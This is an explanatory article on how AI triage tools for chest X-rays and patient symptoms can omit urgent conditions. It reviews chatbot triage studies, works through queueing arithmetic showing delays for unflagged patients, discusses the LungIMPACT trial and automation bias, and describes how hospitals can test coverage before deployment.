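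The chosen outcome can leave out patients in the same way that a label list does. These hypothetical patients all need urgent treatment:

| Patient | Harm from waiting | What happened in the records | Training mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe pneumonia | Death | Intensive care | 1 |
| Severe pneumonia, too frail for intensive care | Death | Died on an ordinary ward | 0 |
| Twisted testicle | Loss of the testicle | Surgery, then home | 0 |
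| Severe allergic reaction | Death | Prompt adrenaline, then home | 0 |
| Plan to take an overdose | Suicide | Psychiatric ward | 0 |

In training, the model learns to give low scores to patients like the last four. Fast treatment kept the patient with the allergic reaction out of intensive care, much as intensive care prevented deaths among the pneumonia patients with asthma in the 1990s data. The other three patients suffer harms that are not measured by whether a patient went to intensive care.

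A developer can use a broader outcome, such as death, emergency surgery or any hospital admission. Admission would cover most of the patients in the table, but it also depends on how many beds a hospital has and how cautious its doctors are. A model trained to predict admission would learn the effects of these factors along with the signs of illness.

*Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning* (Ashour, 2026) reviewed 27 studies of AI and digital triage. Four studies that predicted critical care or deterioration in adult emergency patients had a pooled AUC of 0.874. The 95% prediction interval, which estimates the range for a new setting, was 0.803 to 0.922. In four studies that compared an AI model directly with another triage method, the AI model's AUC was 0.065 to 0.120 higher.

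These results show that the models rank patients well on the chosen outcomes. On those outcomes, a patient with a twisted testicle counts as a correct negative if the model gives him a low score. Ashour cautions that a high AUC does not show that a model works better at the threshold a hospital would use, or that patients do better. Few of the studies tested their models at other hospitals, many did not report calibration properly, and only two covered children.

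Ashour estimates that AI triage could miss 12–38 fewer critical illnesses per 10,000 emergency visits but raise 45–120 more false alarms. These numbers come from a model with assumed thresholds and disease rates, not from hospital observations.

### Do chatbots remove the problem?

A chatbot built on a large language model learns from an enormous amount of text, in which pneumonia appears very often. It has no fixed list of diseases, so its developer cannot forget to add pneumonia the way a symptom checker's developer can.

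Early chatbots gave unsafe triage advice more often than two conventional symptom checkers in a test on 37 emergency patients. *Comparison of Diagnostic and Triage Accuracy* (2023) reports that doctors judged the advice unsafe for 41% of patients with ChatGPT 3.5 and 22% with ChatGPT 4.0, compared with 14% with Ada and 19% with WebMD. Chatbots have improved a great deal since then, and researchers have tested newer ones on larger sets of cases.

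### The ChatGPT Health test

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a health advice tool for the public, in January 2026. Within weeks, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested it in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. They wrote 30 cases in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added measurements such as blood tests. Each of the 60 vignettes appeared in 16 variants, which gave 960 responses. The variants changed the patient's race and sex, whether friends or family played down the symptoms, and whether barriers such as cost made it hard to get care.

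The chatbot had to choose one of four levels: monitor at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24–48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. Three doctors set the correct level for each vignette, and for half of them they accepted either of two neighbouring levels.

Among the vignettes with one correct triage level, ChatGPT Health was right in 93.0% of responses when the patient should see a doctor within weeks and 76.9% when the patient should see one within 24–48 hours. It was right in only 35.2% of responses for patients who could stay at home and 48.4% for emergencies. The paper's abstract gives these last two figures, rounded to 35% and 48%, straight after mentioning dangerous failures, so they are easy to misread as error rates. The chatbot undertriaged emergencies in 33 of 64 responses (51.6%), which Pulse, a British magazine for GPs, correctly reports as 52%.

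Those 64 responses came from four vignettes about two conditions: an asthma attack with signs of approaching respiratory failure, and diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood dangerously acidic.

| Vignette | Undertriaged, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Asthma attack, symptoms only | 15 |
| Asthma attack, with measurements | 13 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 0 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis, with measurements | 5 |

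Asthma therefore accounts for 28 of the 33 errors. Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested four textbook emergencies (stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta) and found no undertriage in 128 responses. Combining the two sets would lower the undertriage rate from 52% to 17%. Neither figure is a good estimate for emergencies in general, because the rate depends heavily on which ones the researchers chose. A reviewer noted in the journal's *Peer Review File* that the main test covered only two emergencies and that the chatbot did well on the classic ones.

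ChatGPT Health's explanations for its wrong answers are more informative than the rate of those answers. In the asthma case, it noted the raised carbon dioxide as an early sign that the patient was not breathing well enough, then gave reasons for not treating it as an emergency. In the ketoacidosis case, it correctly identified the condition, called it early or mild, and still advised against going straight to the emergency department. The chatbot could name the disease, so its error is more like that of a hospital whose software detects consolidation but whose priority settings rank it as routine.

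Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that the pattern could be due to a shortage of very mild and very severe cases in the training data. They added this explanation after a reviewer proposed it, and did not test it. The results also fit several other explanations, including a tendency to choose middle options on a scale.

### OpenAI's reply and a later retest

An OpenAI spokesperson told Medical Economics that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health. The company designed it for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, but in the test it had to answer after one message. The spokesperson added that only a limited number of users had access and that OpenAI was still improving the model.

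The objection has some support. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, ran the 60 original vignettes on six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They could not test ChatGPT Health itself because it was unavailable in Australia, where they work. They varied the wording of the question and the form of the answer. On the four emergency vignettes, the undertriage rates were:

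| Question | Answer as a letter | Answer in free text |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 17% | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | 21% | 50% |

When the models were given the original wording and had to answer with a letter, all the undertriage came from the asthma vignette without measurements. In free-text answers, they typically told patients to get medical help the same day, and to go to the emergency department if, for example, their blood sugar reading was high. This advice counted as "within 24–48 hours" in the scoring, and therefore as undertriage. A doctor who checked a sample of the answers considered most of them safe, and disagreed that the asthma patient had to go to the emergency department.

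Chatbots can score better when they answer freely. An earlier experiment used a different asthma case, written by language models under a doctor's direction. Three of the models tested chose the emergency level in at most 24% of runs when they had to pick a letter, but recommended emergency care every time when they answered in free text.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues argue that the headline rate depends heavily on the format of the test, but they add that their design cannot show whether the format changed the advice or how the advice was scored. They also did not test OpenAI's main claim, that a conversation would fix the errors, because none of their patients could reply. About 60% of the free-text answers depended on information the patient had not yet provided, and a patient without a glucose meter might never provide it.

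Newer models still undertriage some serious respiratory cases. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (2026) compared three chatbots on respiratory questions. Undertriage occurred in 4 of ChatGPT-5.5's 50 high-risk responses, 8 of Gemini 3.5 Flash's 50 and 11 of Grok 4.1's 50.

A chatbot's stated confidence gives little warning of such errors. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) describes a test with 112 psychiatric vignettes in which the chatbots undertriaged 23 emergencies. They rated their confidence as high in all 23, and 95.6% of all confidence ratings in the test were high, so the ratings could not have helped anyone identify the mistakes.

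### Better diagnosis than doctors

Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*, published the strongest evidence for language models in emergency care in the journal *Science*. They took 76 cases from the emergency department of a Boston hospital and gave the written records to two experienced doctors and to o1, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since replaced. Two other doctors scored the suggested diagnoses without knowing who or what had produced them. The table shows how often the suggestions included the right diagnosis or one very close to it:

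| Stage | o1 | Doctor 1 | Doctor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival at triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Seen by emergency doctor | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to hospital | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The model's advantage was largest at triage, where the records contain the least information. Co-author Adam Rodman told Michigan Public (*In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors*, 2026) that the system works with the "messy real-world data" of an emergency department. This is a harder and more realistic test than tidy vignettes, and it makes it difficult to defend a blanket claim that chatbots are worse than doctors.

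But the doctors and the model had to name diseases, and did not have to judge how long each patient could wait. ChatGPT Health's answers about ketoacidosis show that a system can get the diagnosis right and the urgency wrong. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that emergency decisions often centre more on triage and immediate treatment than on diagnostic accuracy. Their comparison also used only text, whereas a nurse at the front desk can see that a patient is struggling to breathe.

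The Boston team also looked for omissions directly, using teaching cases with "cannot-miss" diagnoses, which a doctor must consider because missing them would be dangerous. The preview version of o1 included a median of 92% of these diagnoses at the triage stage, which was not significantly better than GPT-4 or the doctors. Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) tested 21 language models in *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* and found that the models were weakest at listing the possible diagnoses and better at naming the final one.

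A chatbot therefore still uses a list of diseases, but it generates a new one for each patient. It can almost certainly produce the word "pneumonia", yet could leave it off our patient's list. A hospital can read a symptom checker's list before buying the software. To learn how often a chatbot omits pneumonia, staff would have to run many pneumonia cases through it, several times each.

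## What happens to the patient who is not flagged

Triage software doesn't give radiologists more time to read, so each scan that moves forward delays the scans it overtakes. If pneumonia is missing from the labels or the priority settings, our patient's X-ray is likely to be one of those delayed.

In most hospitals, a radiologist will still read that X-ray eventually. The harm depends on how long the reading is delayed and whether the missing flag makes the radiologist more likely to overlook the pneumonia.

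### The arithmetic of a priority queue

Suppose one radiologist receives an average of 8 scans an hour and takes an average of 6 minutes to read each one. The radiologist is busy for 48 minutes of every hour, which queueing theory calls a traffic intensity of 0.8. Scans still wait, because they arrive at irregular intervals and some take much longer than 6 minutes.

Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices*, give formulas for a radiologist who reads flagged scans first but finishes the scan in hand before starting a new one. With only two classes, flagged and unflagged, they simplify to:

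```
traffic         = arrivals per minute × average reading time
flagged traffic = share of scans flagged × traffic
base wait       = arrivals per minute × average of (reading time squared) / 2

first come, first served = base wait / (1 − traffic)
flagged scans            = base wait / (1 − flagged traffic)
unflagged scans          = base wait / ((1 − flagged traffic) × (1 − traffic))
```

The base wait is the average time a new scan waits for the radiologist to finish the current one. If reading times follow an exponential distribution, with many short readings and a few long ones, the average squared reading time is twice the square of the average reading time, or 72. The base wait is then 8/60 × 72 / 2, or 4.8 minutes.

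Without any flags, the average wait is 4.8 / 0.2, or 24 minutes. If the software flags 20% of the scans, the flagged traffic is 0.16. Flagged scans wait 4.8 / 0.84, or 5.7 minutes, and unflagged scans wait 4.8 / (0.84 × 0.2), or 28.6 minutes. The same calculation for longer lists of findings gives:

| Share flagged | Flagged scans | Unflagged scans | All scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 24.0 min | 24.0 min |
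| 20% | 5.7 min | 28.6 min | 24.0 min |
| 38% | 6.9 min | 34.5 min | 24.0 min |
| 60% | 9.2 min | 46.2 min | 24.0 min |

The average wait across all scans stays the same, so any time saved for flagged patients is added to the waits of unflagged ones. Greater Manchester's lists of 32 and 41 findings would have flagged roughly 20% and 38% of X-rays. If neither list covered our patient's pneumonia, moving from the shorter list to the longer one would add another 6 minutes to the wait. A patient whose urgent condition is missing from the list therefore waits longer as the hospital adds other conditions to it.

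A few extra minutes may not matter much, but the delay grows quickly as a department gets busier. At 9 scans an hour instead of 8, the average wait is 54 minutes without flagging, and flagging 38% of scans raises it to 82 minutes for the unflagged ones. At 3 scans an hour, flagging the same share adds only about 20 seconds.

### What the formulas assume

The example has one radiologist, a constant average arrival rate and the same average reading time for flagged and unflagged scans. It also assumes that the software works instantly and doesn't change how long a reading takes.

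Thompson, Fergus and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time*, checked two of the usual assumptions against records from the University of Chicago. An exponential curve fitted the times between arriving exams almost perfectly and the reading times for most exams very well. It fitted reading times less well for scans showing a clot in the lung's arteries, where each radiologist had few cases. The average reading time was about 12 minutes for those scans and 6.1 minutes for exams outside the software's scope, close to the 6 minutes in the example. The team estimated reading times from the time between completed cases, and only for trainee radiologists.

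Some radiologists break off to read a flagged scan as soon as it arrives. In the 20% example, flagged scans would then wait only 1.1 minutes, while the average wait for the rest, including interruptions, would rise to 29.7. (Mastrianni and colleagues print a separate pair of formulas for two classes *without* interruption. With these inputs, that pair gives 1.1 and 29.7 minutes too, so it appears to describe the radiologist who breaks off.)

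### Queueing studies from the FDA

Researchers at the FDA first modelled the benefit to patients whose disease the software is looking for. In *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms* (Thompson, Levine and colleagues, 2023), the software saved these patients about 2 minutes of waiting in a quiet clinic and about 36 minutes in a busy clinic with one radiologist and 10-minute readings. The paper also mentions a saving of "about an hour" in a busy clinic, but this can't be right for those settings, because the average wait without the software would be only 40 minutes. The researchers did not model urgent diseases that the software does not look for, and left them to future work.

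Mastrianni and colleagues studied that question with brain scans. In their first experiment, one device flagged large vessel occlusion, a blocked artery that causes a stroke, and no device checked for subdural haemorrhage, a bleed between the brain and the skull. The team simulated 10,000 patients in each of 1,000 trials and compared the results with the theory.

The software always shortened the wait for patients with a blocked artery by more than it lengthened the wait for patients with a bleed. At a traffic intensity of 0.8, it saved the most time for patients with a blocked artery when it wrongly flagged about 20% of the analysed scans that showed no blocked artery. At that setting, patients with a bleed waited up to about 15 minutes longer than without the software. With more false alarms, the time saved shrank and the delay for patients with a bleed grew to about 50 minutes.

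The average time saved can be expected to exceed the average delay, because the saving is shared by a few patients while the delay is spread over everyone else, most of whom have nothing urgent. A short delay for a patient with an untreated bleed could still matter more than a long saving for someone else, so the comparison doesn't show that the trade is safe.

Adding a second device can make unflagged patients wait longer. A later experiment in the paper adds software for subdural haemorrhage. It also includes a third condition that neither device is designed to detect, subarachnoid haemorrhage, which is another kind of bleed around the brain. By the formulas above and the paper's inputs, the first device alone flags about 6% of all scans and adds about 6 minutes to an unflagged patient's two-hour wait. Both devices together flag about 23% of scans and add about 27 minutes.

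Some patients with the third condition, subarachnoid bleeding, would get priority by accident. The second device wrongly flags about 7% of scans without its target disease, so under the paper's assumptions it would flag roughly one in 15 subarachnoid bleeds. The share could be higher in practice, because one kind of bleed may look like another.

These delays are long partly because the team set every reading time at 30 minutes. Shorter reading times would reduce the delays proportionally but leave the percentages the same. The ranking of the three conditions by urgency was also hypothetical. The team has published its software, so a hospital can enter its own figures. FDA's *Catalog of Regulatory Science Tools to Help Assess New Medical Devices* lists the software as a way to estimate both delays and time savings.

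The Chicago data suggest that a narrow device does little harm to other patients. Thompson, Fergus and colleagues compared 11,252 scans from before and after the hospital introduced software for lung clots. During working hours, the average time from scan to first report for patients with a clot fell from 68.9 to 46.7 minutes. On nights, weekends and holidays, it fell only from 44.8 to 42.0 minutes, a difference that could be due to chance. The FDA's model, which assumed three radiologists, had predicted savings of 29.6 and 2.1 minutes respectively. A fourth radiologist would have removed nearly all the benefit during working hours.

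The study did not measure other patients' waits. But the software's accuracy and the rarity of clots imply that it flagged only about one in 200 of all the exams those radiologists read, so it probably lengthened those waits by about 1% at most. Software that flags a fifth or more of chest X-rays could delay other patients much more.

### A simulated chest X-ray worklist

In *Smart chest X-ray worklist prioritization using artificial intelligence*, Baltruschat, Steinmeister and colleagues (2020) replaced the constant arrival rate with timings from a real hospital. They recorded when staff at a university hospital in Hamburg took and reported 1,408 chest X-rays, then simulated about a million X-rays over 11,000 days, including night shifts, breaks and backlogs.

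The AI model looked for eight findings, which two radiologists had ranked by urgency. Pneumothorax came first. "Infiltrate", the kind of lung shadow that pneumonia often causes, came fourth. The table shows the average and longest times from X-ray to report, in minutes:

| Worklist | Pneumothorax | Infiltrate | Normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 80 / 890 | 80 / 916 | 80 / 940 |
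| AI priority | 36 / 1,178 | 59 / 2,144 | 114 / 2,093 |
| AI priority with a maximum wait | 39 / 979 | 58 / 1,279 | 114 / 1,412 |
| Perfect AI | 30 / 320 | 50 / 1,110 | 132 / 2,087 |

Our patient would do well here because infiltrate is on the list, so the average time to a report would fall from 80 minutes to 59. If the developers had left infiltrate out and the X-ray showed nothing else, the system would have put the patient in the normal group. The average time would then have risen from 80 minutes to 114, and the longest from about 16 hours to 35.

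Even 114 minutes probably underestimates the wait for a patient whom the software doesn't flag at all. At the setting the team used, the software had a 5% false alarm rate for each of the eight findings. If those errors were independent, about a third of normal X-rays would get at least one false flag and move up. With a perfect AI, which raises no false alarms, the average for normal X-rays was 132 minutes. Software that detects the listed findings more accurately can therefore make a patient with an omitted condition wait longer.

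Baltruschat and colleagues were mainly worried about ordinary misses. At the setting that gave the best average times, the model missed 18% of pneumothoraces and 25% of infiltrates, and those X-rays could end up at the back of the queue. Making the model more sensitive did not solve this. With a miss rate of 5%, the longest time for pneumothorax was 1,293 minutes, longer than before, perhaps because the extra false alarms delayed the remaining misses.

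The team addressed this by setting a maximum wait, after which the system gives an X-ray the highest priority, whatever the AI found. This reduced the longest time for pneumothorax from 1,178 to 979 minutes and added only 3 minutes to the average.

A maximum wait also protects patients with omitted conditions, because it depends only on how long an X-ray has waited. In the normal group, it cut the longest time from 35 hours to under 24 but barely changed the average, and 24 hours is far too long for severe pneumonia. A hospital can't keep lowering the limit, because eventually every X-ray would reach top priority and they would again be read first come, first served.

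The simulation's accuracy figures are a weakness. The training images came mainly from outpatients, while most of the Hamburg patients were inpatients, and Baltruschat and colleagues expected the model to do worse on them.

Delays can be much longer elsewhere. Irmici and colleagues describe a simulation by Annarumma and colleagues in which AI triage cut the reporting delay for critical chest X-rays from 11.2 days to 2.7 days. In a department with a similar backlog, a patient at the back of the queue could wait days longer.

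### What happened in a randomised trial

LungIMPACT, the qXR trial by Woznitza and colleagues, tested prioritisation in real hospitals from July 2023 to December 2024. It covered adults whose GPs had requested a chest X-ray. The team randomly assigned whole weekdays at each hospital trust to have prioritisation on or off. On both kinds of day, the software analysed the X-rays and showed its marks to the person writing the report, so the trial tested only the effect of moving X-rays up the queue.

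| Median time from X-ray | Priority off | Priority on |
|---|---|---|
| To report | 47.0 hours | 34.1 hours |
| To CT scan | 53 days | 53 days |
| To CT scan, if within 14 days | 8 days | 8 days |
| To lung cancer diagnosis | 46 days | 44 days |
| To start of cancer treatment | 72.5 days | 76 days |

Only the change in reporting time was statistically significant. Woznitza and colleagues found no significant difference in how advanced the cancers were at diagnosis. They concluded that hospitals using AI on GP-requested chest X-rays in this setting should not use it to prioritise the worklist.

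The trial paper gives reporting times for each group of days as a whole, with no separate figure for unflagged X-rays. A lower median doesn't rule out a longer wait for unflagged X-rays, because the median can fall while the slowest reports become slower. The slowest quarter of reports took at least 93 hours with prioritisation and at least 99 hours without, so there is no sign of a large delay among the faster three quarters. The published figures don't show whether reports in the slowest quarter took longer with prioritisation.

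The comparison could also understate the harm. Reports took about two days, so an X-ray taken on a Monday with prioritisation off could still have been waiting on Tuesday, when prioritisation was on and flagged X-rays were arriving. If the hospital kept both days' X-rays on one worklist, the flagged ones would have delayed the comparison group as well. Some of the 13-hour difference could then reflect slower reports for the "off" days.

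### Why faster reports did not lead to faster diagnosis

Thirteen hours is about 1% of the 46 days to a lung cancer diagnosis. The team planned the trial to detect a difference of 10 days, so it could not have detected an improvement of half a day.

Most of the delay came after the report. Nick Woznitza, who led the trial, told UCLH (2026), the London hospital trust that ran it, that "the bottleneck isn't the reporting; it's everything that happens next". The steps he listed were telling the patient, the CT appointment, the clinic appointment and the specialists' meeting. England's lung cancer pathway calls for a CT scan within 72 hours of a suspicious X-ray, ideally on the same day. In the trial, 477 CT scans took place within 72 hours, 172 of them on the same day.

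In an earlier trial by members of the same team, radiographers reported the X-ray immediately and sent patients with suspicious results for a CT scan that day. The median time to diagnosis fell from 63 to 32 days. The trial included only 49 cancers, so the size of the benefit is uncertain, but the result supports the explanation that faster reports help when patients can have the next test promptly.

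By the same reasoning, an extra half-day for an unflagged X-ray may not delay a cancer diagnosis much. A delay matters more for our pneumonia patient, because treatment can start as soon as a doctor recognises the disease. An extra 34 minutes, the average delay for a normal X-ray in the Hamburg simulation, would use up about a seventh of NICE's four-hour limit for giving the first antibiotics.

### Does a missing flag make readers miss more?

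The queueing calculations assume that a late reading is as good as an early one. But a radiologist who sees that the software found nothing may look less carefully. This would be an example of automation bias, the tendency to follow a computer's output even when one's own independent judgement would have been better.

Woznitza and colleagues describe two ways in which repeatedly checking flagged X-rays could affect a reader. The reader could become less alert to disease on X-rays that the AI has labelled normal, which would make an omission by the AI more dangerous. Or many false alarms could make the reader stop trusting the AI, which would mostly weaken the benefit of the flags.

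LungIMPACT gives some relevant figures. After the trial, the team sorted the 558 patients with lung cancer by whether the AI and the radiology report had called the original X-ray normal:

| AI | Report | Patients | Median time to diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | Abnormal | 450 | 38 days |
| Normal | Abnormal | 22 | 50 days |
| Abnormal | Normal | 53 | 106 days |
| Normal | Normal | 33 | 177 days |

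The X-ray report recorded an abnormality in 450 of the 503 patients (89%) whose X-rays the AI classified as abnormal, but in only 22 of the 55 (40%) whose X-rays it classified as normal. Either automation bias or cancers that are hard to see would produce this pattern. UCLH notes that X-rays detect only about four in five lung cancers, and neither the software nor the radiologist can find a tumour that doesn't show up on the image.

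The trial can't separate these explanations because readers saw the AI's marks on every day of the study. Woznitza and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell what readers would have found without the marks.

Some evidence also suggests that readers didn't simply copy the software. The AI and the report disagreed about at least one finding in 30% of X-rays. Expert reviewers identified 5,777 findings that the AI had missed, most of them presumably because a reader had reported them. Readers also overruled the AI's abnormal result in 53 patients who turned out to have cancer, which suggests that they distrusted it. This evidence doesn't show how carefully they read the X-rays that the AI had called normal.

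A direct experiment would give radiologists the same X-rays with and without the AI's output, including some on which the AI wrongly shows nothing. The number to look at is how often they miss the disease on those X-rays. In this invented example, 1,000 patients have an abnormal X-ray, and 100 of them have a condition missing from the label list:

| Patients | Missed without AI | Missed with AI |
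|---|---|---|
| 900 with a listed condition | 90 | 45 |
| 100 with the omitted condition | 10 | 20 |
| All 1,000 | 100 | 65 |

The AI reduces total misses by a third but doubles misses of the omitted condition. Woznitza and colleagues cite two studies in which AI help raised readers' AUC, from 0.861 to 0.886 in one and from 0.71 to 0.81 in the other. Averages like these can't rule out the pattern in the bottom half of the table.

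### When a second look protects the patient

If a radiologist reads every X-ray in full and forms an opinion before seeing the AI's result, an omission should only delay the patient's diagnosis. The radiologist would recognise our patient's consolidation just as well as without the software. Hiding the result until the radiologist has written a first opinion would help keep the reading independent, although the order of the worklist can still reveal which X-rays the software flagged.

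Even a fully independent reading comes too late if the patient deteriorates first. A doctor on the ward or in the emergency department may look at the X-ray before the radiologist does, which can spare the patient a long wait. But Baltruschat and colleagues warn that when reports are delayed, the doctors who requested the X-rays are more likely to rely on their own reading and could miss subtle but dangerous findings.

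The protection is weaker when the software's output shapes the human decision. A radiologist who starts from a list of AI findings may check only those. A triage nurse who sees a suggested colour before choosing one has no separate opinion to compare it with. The nurse's choice may determine how soon a doctor sees the patient.

The patient may also get no second look. If software reports "unremarkable" X-rays without a radiologist, as the Danish researchers proposed, a condition it isn't set up or trained to detect will be missed unless someone else happens to examine the image. The same happens if a symptom checker tells our patient to stay at home, because no clinician knows about the patient.

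## Testing for missing categories before the system goes live

A hospital can look for missing categories before it uses the software to prioritize patients. It can't find them from the supplier's accuracy figure, because suppliers normally test the software only on conditions it is supposed to detect.

Suppose that 1,000 of a hospital's patients need an urgent report. Of these, 900 have conditions on the label list, and 100 have pneumonia, which is not on it:

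| Urgent cases | Patients | Flagged | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed conditions | 900 | 855 | 95% |
| Pneumonia, unlisted | 100 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 1,000 | 855 | 85.5% |

The supplier would publish a sensitivity of 95%, which is correct for the listed conditions. Across all the hospital's urgent patients, sensitivity is 85.5%, and 100 of the 145 missed patients have pneumonia. If the supplier improved the model until it flagged 99% of patients with listed conditions, the hospital would still miss 109 patients.

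The published figure would be 95% whether the hospital had 10 pneumonia patients or 500, because none of them is in the test.

### How a test set leaves conditions out

*External Validation of an Artificial Intelligence Triaging System for Chest X-Rays* (Castilla, D'Amorim and colleagues, 2025) tested a Brazilian product called TRIA on 1,045 X-rays from a teaching hospital in São Paulo. External validation means testing a model on patients from a hospital that supplied none of its training data.

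TRIA has labels for six findings and a general classifier for "abnormal". Its developers chose the findings based on their importance in an emergency department and how much labelled data was available, so a condition could be missing from the list only because it had too little labelled data.

The test included 568 X-rays with normal reports and 477 with abnormal reports that contained at least one of seven keywords: pneumonia, opacity, cardiomegaly, pneumothorax, effusion, nodule or mass. TRIA's labels cover all seven. An X-ray showing only free air in the abdomen, a sign of a perforated bowel, would be left out of the test unless its report happened to mention a keyword, as in "no pneumothorax".

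With the rule used in the commercial product, TRIA flagged 92.2% of the abnormal X-rays. Castilla and colleagues cite the results to support their description of the general classifier as a safeguard for unlisted conditions. The classifier may well be a safeguard, since its training images included some unlisted conditions. But the team picked the abnormal test cases using keywords for listed conditions, so the 92.2% is not evidence that the classifier catches unlisted ones.

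Their error analysis is more useful. TRIA missed an opacity on 38 X-rays but still classed 25 of them as abnormal, so a general "abnormal" label can flag many patients whom a specific label misses.

TRIA performed worst on consolidation, the finding that matters to our pneumonia patient. It detected consolidation in 34 of 41 patients but also reported it in about a third of the patients who didn't have it. Consolidation had the fewest positive training images of the six findings, 2,483 compared with 32,053 for opacity. NeuralMed, which makes TRIA, funded the study and employs several of its authors, although hospital researchers selected the cases.

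### A coverage table

A hospital can check for omissions by listing the urgent conditions it sees and asking four questions about each. This table is for an invented hospital with invented chest X-ray software:

| Urgent condition | Can the model output it? | Trained and tested on it? | Priority assigned? | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | Yes, as consolidation | Yes, 60 test cases | No | None |
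| Pneumothorax | Yes | Yes, but only 8 test cases without a chest drain | Critical | Emergency doctor checks the image at once |
| Perforated bowel | No | No | No | Radiographer phones the radiologist |

The software reliably moves a patient up the queue only if the first three answers are all "yes". In the pneumonia row, one of these answers is "no", and there is no fallback. Adding consolidation to the priority settings would correct this row, but no change to the settings would correct the row for perforated bowel.

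The second column should contain numbers, because a "yes" can rest on very weak evidence. For pneumothorax, the eight cases without a drain are the ones that matter, since those patients may still be waiting for treatment. For consolidation in TRIA, the entry would be "41 test cases, 34 detected, many false alarms".

A fallback has to work within the time the condition allows. Having a radiologist eventually read every X-ray is not enough for severe pneumonia if the queue sometimes lasts a day. A maximum wait of two hours might be enough if the department has the staff to meet it.

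Once triage software is in use, staff may also stop alerting colleagues to abnormalities they notice. *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026), guidance from the Royal College of Radiologists, gives the hypothetical example of a child with a bleed in the brain. The hospital's triage software is approved only for adults, so it doesn't prioritise the child's CT scan. The radiographer sees the abnormality but tells nobody, assuming that the software will flag it, and the report is several hours late.

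The child's case also shows that a disease may need more than one row. A "bleed in the brain" row would get three confident answers for adults and none for children. The College cites a study that found suitability for children was unclear in 41% of devices, and it advises hospitals to have the supplier confirm in writing which patients the software covers.

### Who should draw up the rows

The doctors who treat urgent patients and the people who take and report the scans should decide together which conditions go in the table. For chest X-rays, this means emergency, respiratory and intensive care doctors, as well as radiologists and radiographers. Surgeons should also contribute, because without them the table may omit perforated bowel.

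The Royal College of Radiologists' *AI deployment fundamentals for medical imaging* (2024) recommends that a core group of clinical leads, imaging leads and technical experts start the project, with clinicians, managers, patients and IT staff joining in a wider group. They agree on the range of findings and consider the effect on other clinical areas. The College doesn't ask them for a table of urgent conditions, but they are the right people to write one.

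What the group notices depends on who is in it. In Greater Manchester, chest specialists chose the priority findings for a lung cancer project, and a group like that could easily overlook an abdominal emergency. Members may also forget uncommon conditions, so the group should check its list against a year or two of emergency diagnoses, urgent radiology reports and records of past delays.

The supplier's list of findings is a poor starting point for the table. Every item on it gets a "yes" in the first column by definition, so the table can't reveal a missing label. The list also names findings, whereas doctors need to know about conditions. A group that starts with "consolidation" will tick it off without asking whether the software can detect faint pneumonia or pneumonia in a child.

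The supplier is still the best source for filling in the cells. The College tells hospitals to request documents on the software's intended purpose, limitations, risks and training data. If the supplier can't say how many pneumonia cases it used in testing, the hospital should enter "unknown" and treat it as a "no" until local tests provide an answer.

The table cannot include a condition that nobody thought of. This is also the main weakness of schema completion, which labels expected subtypes in advance.

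### Sending known cases through the live settings

The table records what people believe about the system. A hospital can check those beliefs by running old X-rays with known diagnoses through the whole system and seeing where each one appears in the queue.

The College recommends testing a set of positive and negative cases from the hospital's own archive, to confirm that the software works with local patients, staff, scanners and systems. Its example is X-rays from patients with lung cancer. To look for omissions, a team would need cases of every condition in the coverage table:

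1. The team collects several X-rays for each condition, plus some clear chests, and writes down the priority that each one should get.
2. It sends them along the same route as a new X-ray, with the same software version, thresholds and priority settings that patients will encounter, but into a test copy of the worklist.
3. It compares each X-ray's priority with the expected one and investigates every difference.

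The condition being tested should appear alone in most of the test images. Otherwise the software could prioritize a pneumonia patient because of a nodule in the same image, and the team would wrongly conclude that the software covers pneumonia.

Staff need to look at both the model's findings and the final priority, because the combination indicates where the fault lies:

| Result for the pneumonia cases | Likely cause |
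|---|---|
| Consolidation reported, priority routine | Missing or incorrect entry in the priority settings |
| Consolidation never reported | No label, a module switched off, or a threshold set far too high |
| Dense pneumonia reported, faint pneumonia not | Weak performance on a subtype |
| No result from the software | The X-ray never reached it, or it rejected the image |

A few cases are enough to reveal a complete omission. If the software flags 90% of pneumonias, it has a one in 100,000 chance of missing five typical cases in a row, so five misses out of five almost certainly mean that something is wrong.

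Ten successes out of ten are much weaker evidence, because software that flags only 74% of pneumonias would get that result about one time in 20. This kind of test can show whether the system can flag a condition at all, but a hospital needs a much larger sample to measure sensitivity.

The test includes clear chest images because software that marks everything as urgent would pass a test made up only of sick patients. Working software should mark the clear images as routine.

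### Repeating the tests after an update

A passed test applies only to the versions and settings that the team tested. In its 2026 guidance, the Royal College of Radiologists describes a breast screening service that updated the software on its mammography machines. The AI tool then marked nearly 50% of women for recall, triple the previous share, because the new images had different contrast and processing. Staff had to set a new threshold for the updated machines. A test with only cancer cases might have missed the problem, since a tool that recalls half of all women will still recall most of those with cancer.

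The College's other example is an update to a tool that measures lung nodules on CT scans. An audit compared the old and new versions on the same scans and found different nodule counts in 80% of cases. In about 20% of patients, the difference in measured size was large enough to change the follow-up plan.

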